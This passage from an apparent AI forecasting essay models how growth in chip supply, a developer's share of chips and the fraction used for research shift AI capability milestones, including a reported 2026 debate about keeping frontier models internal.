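They then apply the rule to OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028:

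| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown in growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2030, and one due in 2033 would arrive in 2038.

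The delays could be even longer. Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that differ in size but use the same training methods. More training compute lengthened the time horizon roughly as the model predicts, but the largest versions showed some sign of diminishing returns. Including this effect in the model raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

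The assumption about human researchers has little effect on the result. If they also contribute to better software, and their number keeps growing at OpenAI's past rate, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, so its delays apply only if AI does not start to speed up its own research greatly.

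Two developments since 2025 have weakened the forecast. OpenAI has raised its spending plans, so the slowdown may be milder. The time horizon has also grown faster than the rule allows. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, or six- to eightfold growth a year, while OpenAI's research compute grew only three- to fourfold in 2025. If both figures are right, c was between 1.3 and 1.9.

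The faster growth may not last. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks a likely cause is that, starting in 2024, developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. Progress could then slow even if chip supply stayed on trend, and a slowdown in chip supply would slow it further.

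Other forecasters expect smaller effects. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on computing power will slow the horizon's growth somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will partly offset this. In the AI Futures Project's model, slower growth in computing power and staff delays a superhuman coder by only about a year, because that milestone comes fairly soon, before most of any slowdown.

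The simplest forecasting methods hide this risk. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the speedup at 2 times, expected the gain above 1 to double every five months, and thought AI could replace a company's programmers at about 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

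That points to spring 2028. The calculation leaves out computing power and implicitly assumes that whatever has driven the trend will continue. The project's full model does adjust for changes in compute growth.

### Which of the three numbers matters most

The product of stock, share and research fraction can show how much each number matters. Take a developer like OpenAI at the end of 2026, with 14% of a working stock of 41 million H100e and a research fraction of 55%:

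41 million × 0.14 × 0.55 ≈ 3.2 million H100e

In the base case, the stock grows 2.2 times a year and the other two numbers stay the same. Research compute then reaches 15 million H100e after two years. Changing one number at a time gives these results, relative to the base case:

| Change | Research compute after 2 years | Research compute after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 2.5 times a year | 1.3× | 3.6× |
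| Stock grows 1.8 times a year | 0.67× | 0.13× |
| Share doubles to 28% within 2 years | 2× | 2× |
| Share falls to 10% within 2 years | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Research fraction rises to 80% | 1.45× | 1.45× |
| Research fraction falls to 40% | 0.73× | 0.73× |

Over two years, the developer's share has the largest effect. Doubling it would take about a third of the world's new chips, which is ambitious but possible. The research fraction matters about as much as the growth of the stock. Over ten years, the growth of the stock matters far more than the other two because it compounds. A stock that grows 2.5 times a year would end up 27 times as large as one that starts at the same size and grows 1.8 times a year. The share could rise at most sevenfold, even if the developer took every new chip in the world, and the research fraction could not double.

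In a model like the one by Whitfill and colleagues, where progress depends only on research compute, doubling the share brings every later milestone forward by about 11 months, and raising the research fraction to 80% brings it forward by about 6. If the stock grows 1.8 times a year, a milestone reached after two years in the base case comes 8 months later, and one reached after ten years comes more than 3 years later. These shifts don't depend on c, because c determines how capable AI is at a given level of research compute, not when the developer reaches that level.

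Takeoff forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort on estimating the developer's share and the research fraction when forecasting one or two years, and on estimating chip production when forecasting the 2030s.

The split within research could matter more than any of these over a short period. In a model with a separate term for experiments, the roughly sixfold shift towards them in Dean's forecast would be a much larger boost than a doubled share. But the boost exists only if experiments start from as low a level as he assumes, which is doubtful for OpenAI.

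### What could change the research fraction quickly

A developer can switch chips from serving customers to research without waiting for a new factory or data center, so the fraction of its chips used for research can change faster than the total stock of chips or the developer's share of that stock. A sudden change would most likely come from a decision about whether to sell its best models.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that staff were already discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold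 back.

Keeping the best model internal would not necessarily free many chips. Customers could keep using older models, and while computing power is scarce, they might take up as many chips as before. The share of chips used for research would rise if customers left for a competitor with better models, or if the developer limited sales because its own researchers could make better use of the chips. AI 2027 describes the second case.

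Most of the chips would be useful straight away. Running AI researchers is the same kind of work as running models for customers, so even chips designed for inference could do it. Large training runs are harder to expand this way, because they need many well-connected chips in one place.

The cost would come later, as lost revenue. Raising the research fraction from 55% to 80% multiplies research compute by 1.45. If lost sales kept the developer's share of the world's chips flat when it would otherwise have doubled in two years, that gain would be gone after about 13 months. A developer might accept this if it expected the extra research to produce a decisive improvement within a year. With long contracts and large cash reserves like Anthropic's, it could keep its existing chips for about a year.

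Safety concerns could also lower the research fraction. Some of the employees in the Axios report thought training should stop. If a company paused training and used the chips to serve customers with its existing models, its revenue would rise and its research compute would fall. If it instead used the chips to study the safety of those models, the research fraction would stay high while progress in capabilities slowed, and a forecaster who looked only at the fraction would miss the slowdown.

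The main models handle such decisions poorly. The AI Futures Project's fixed percentages don't change with them, and the planner in *GATE* moves chips between training and inference only to increase consumption. The AI Futures Project also says its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes voluntary or legally required pauses. But its new simulation of training runs lets it estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. The same method could estimate the effect if a company makes that reduction itself.
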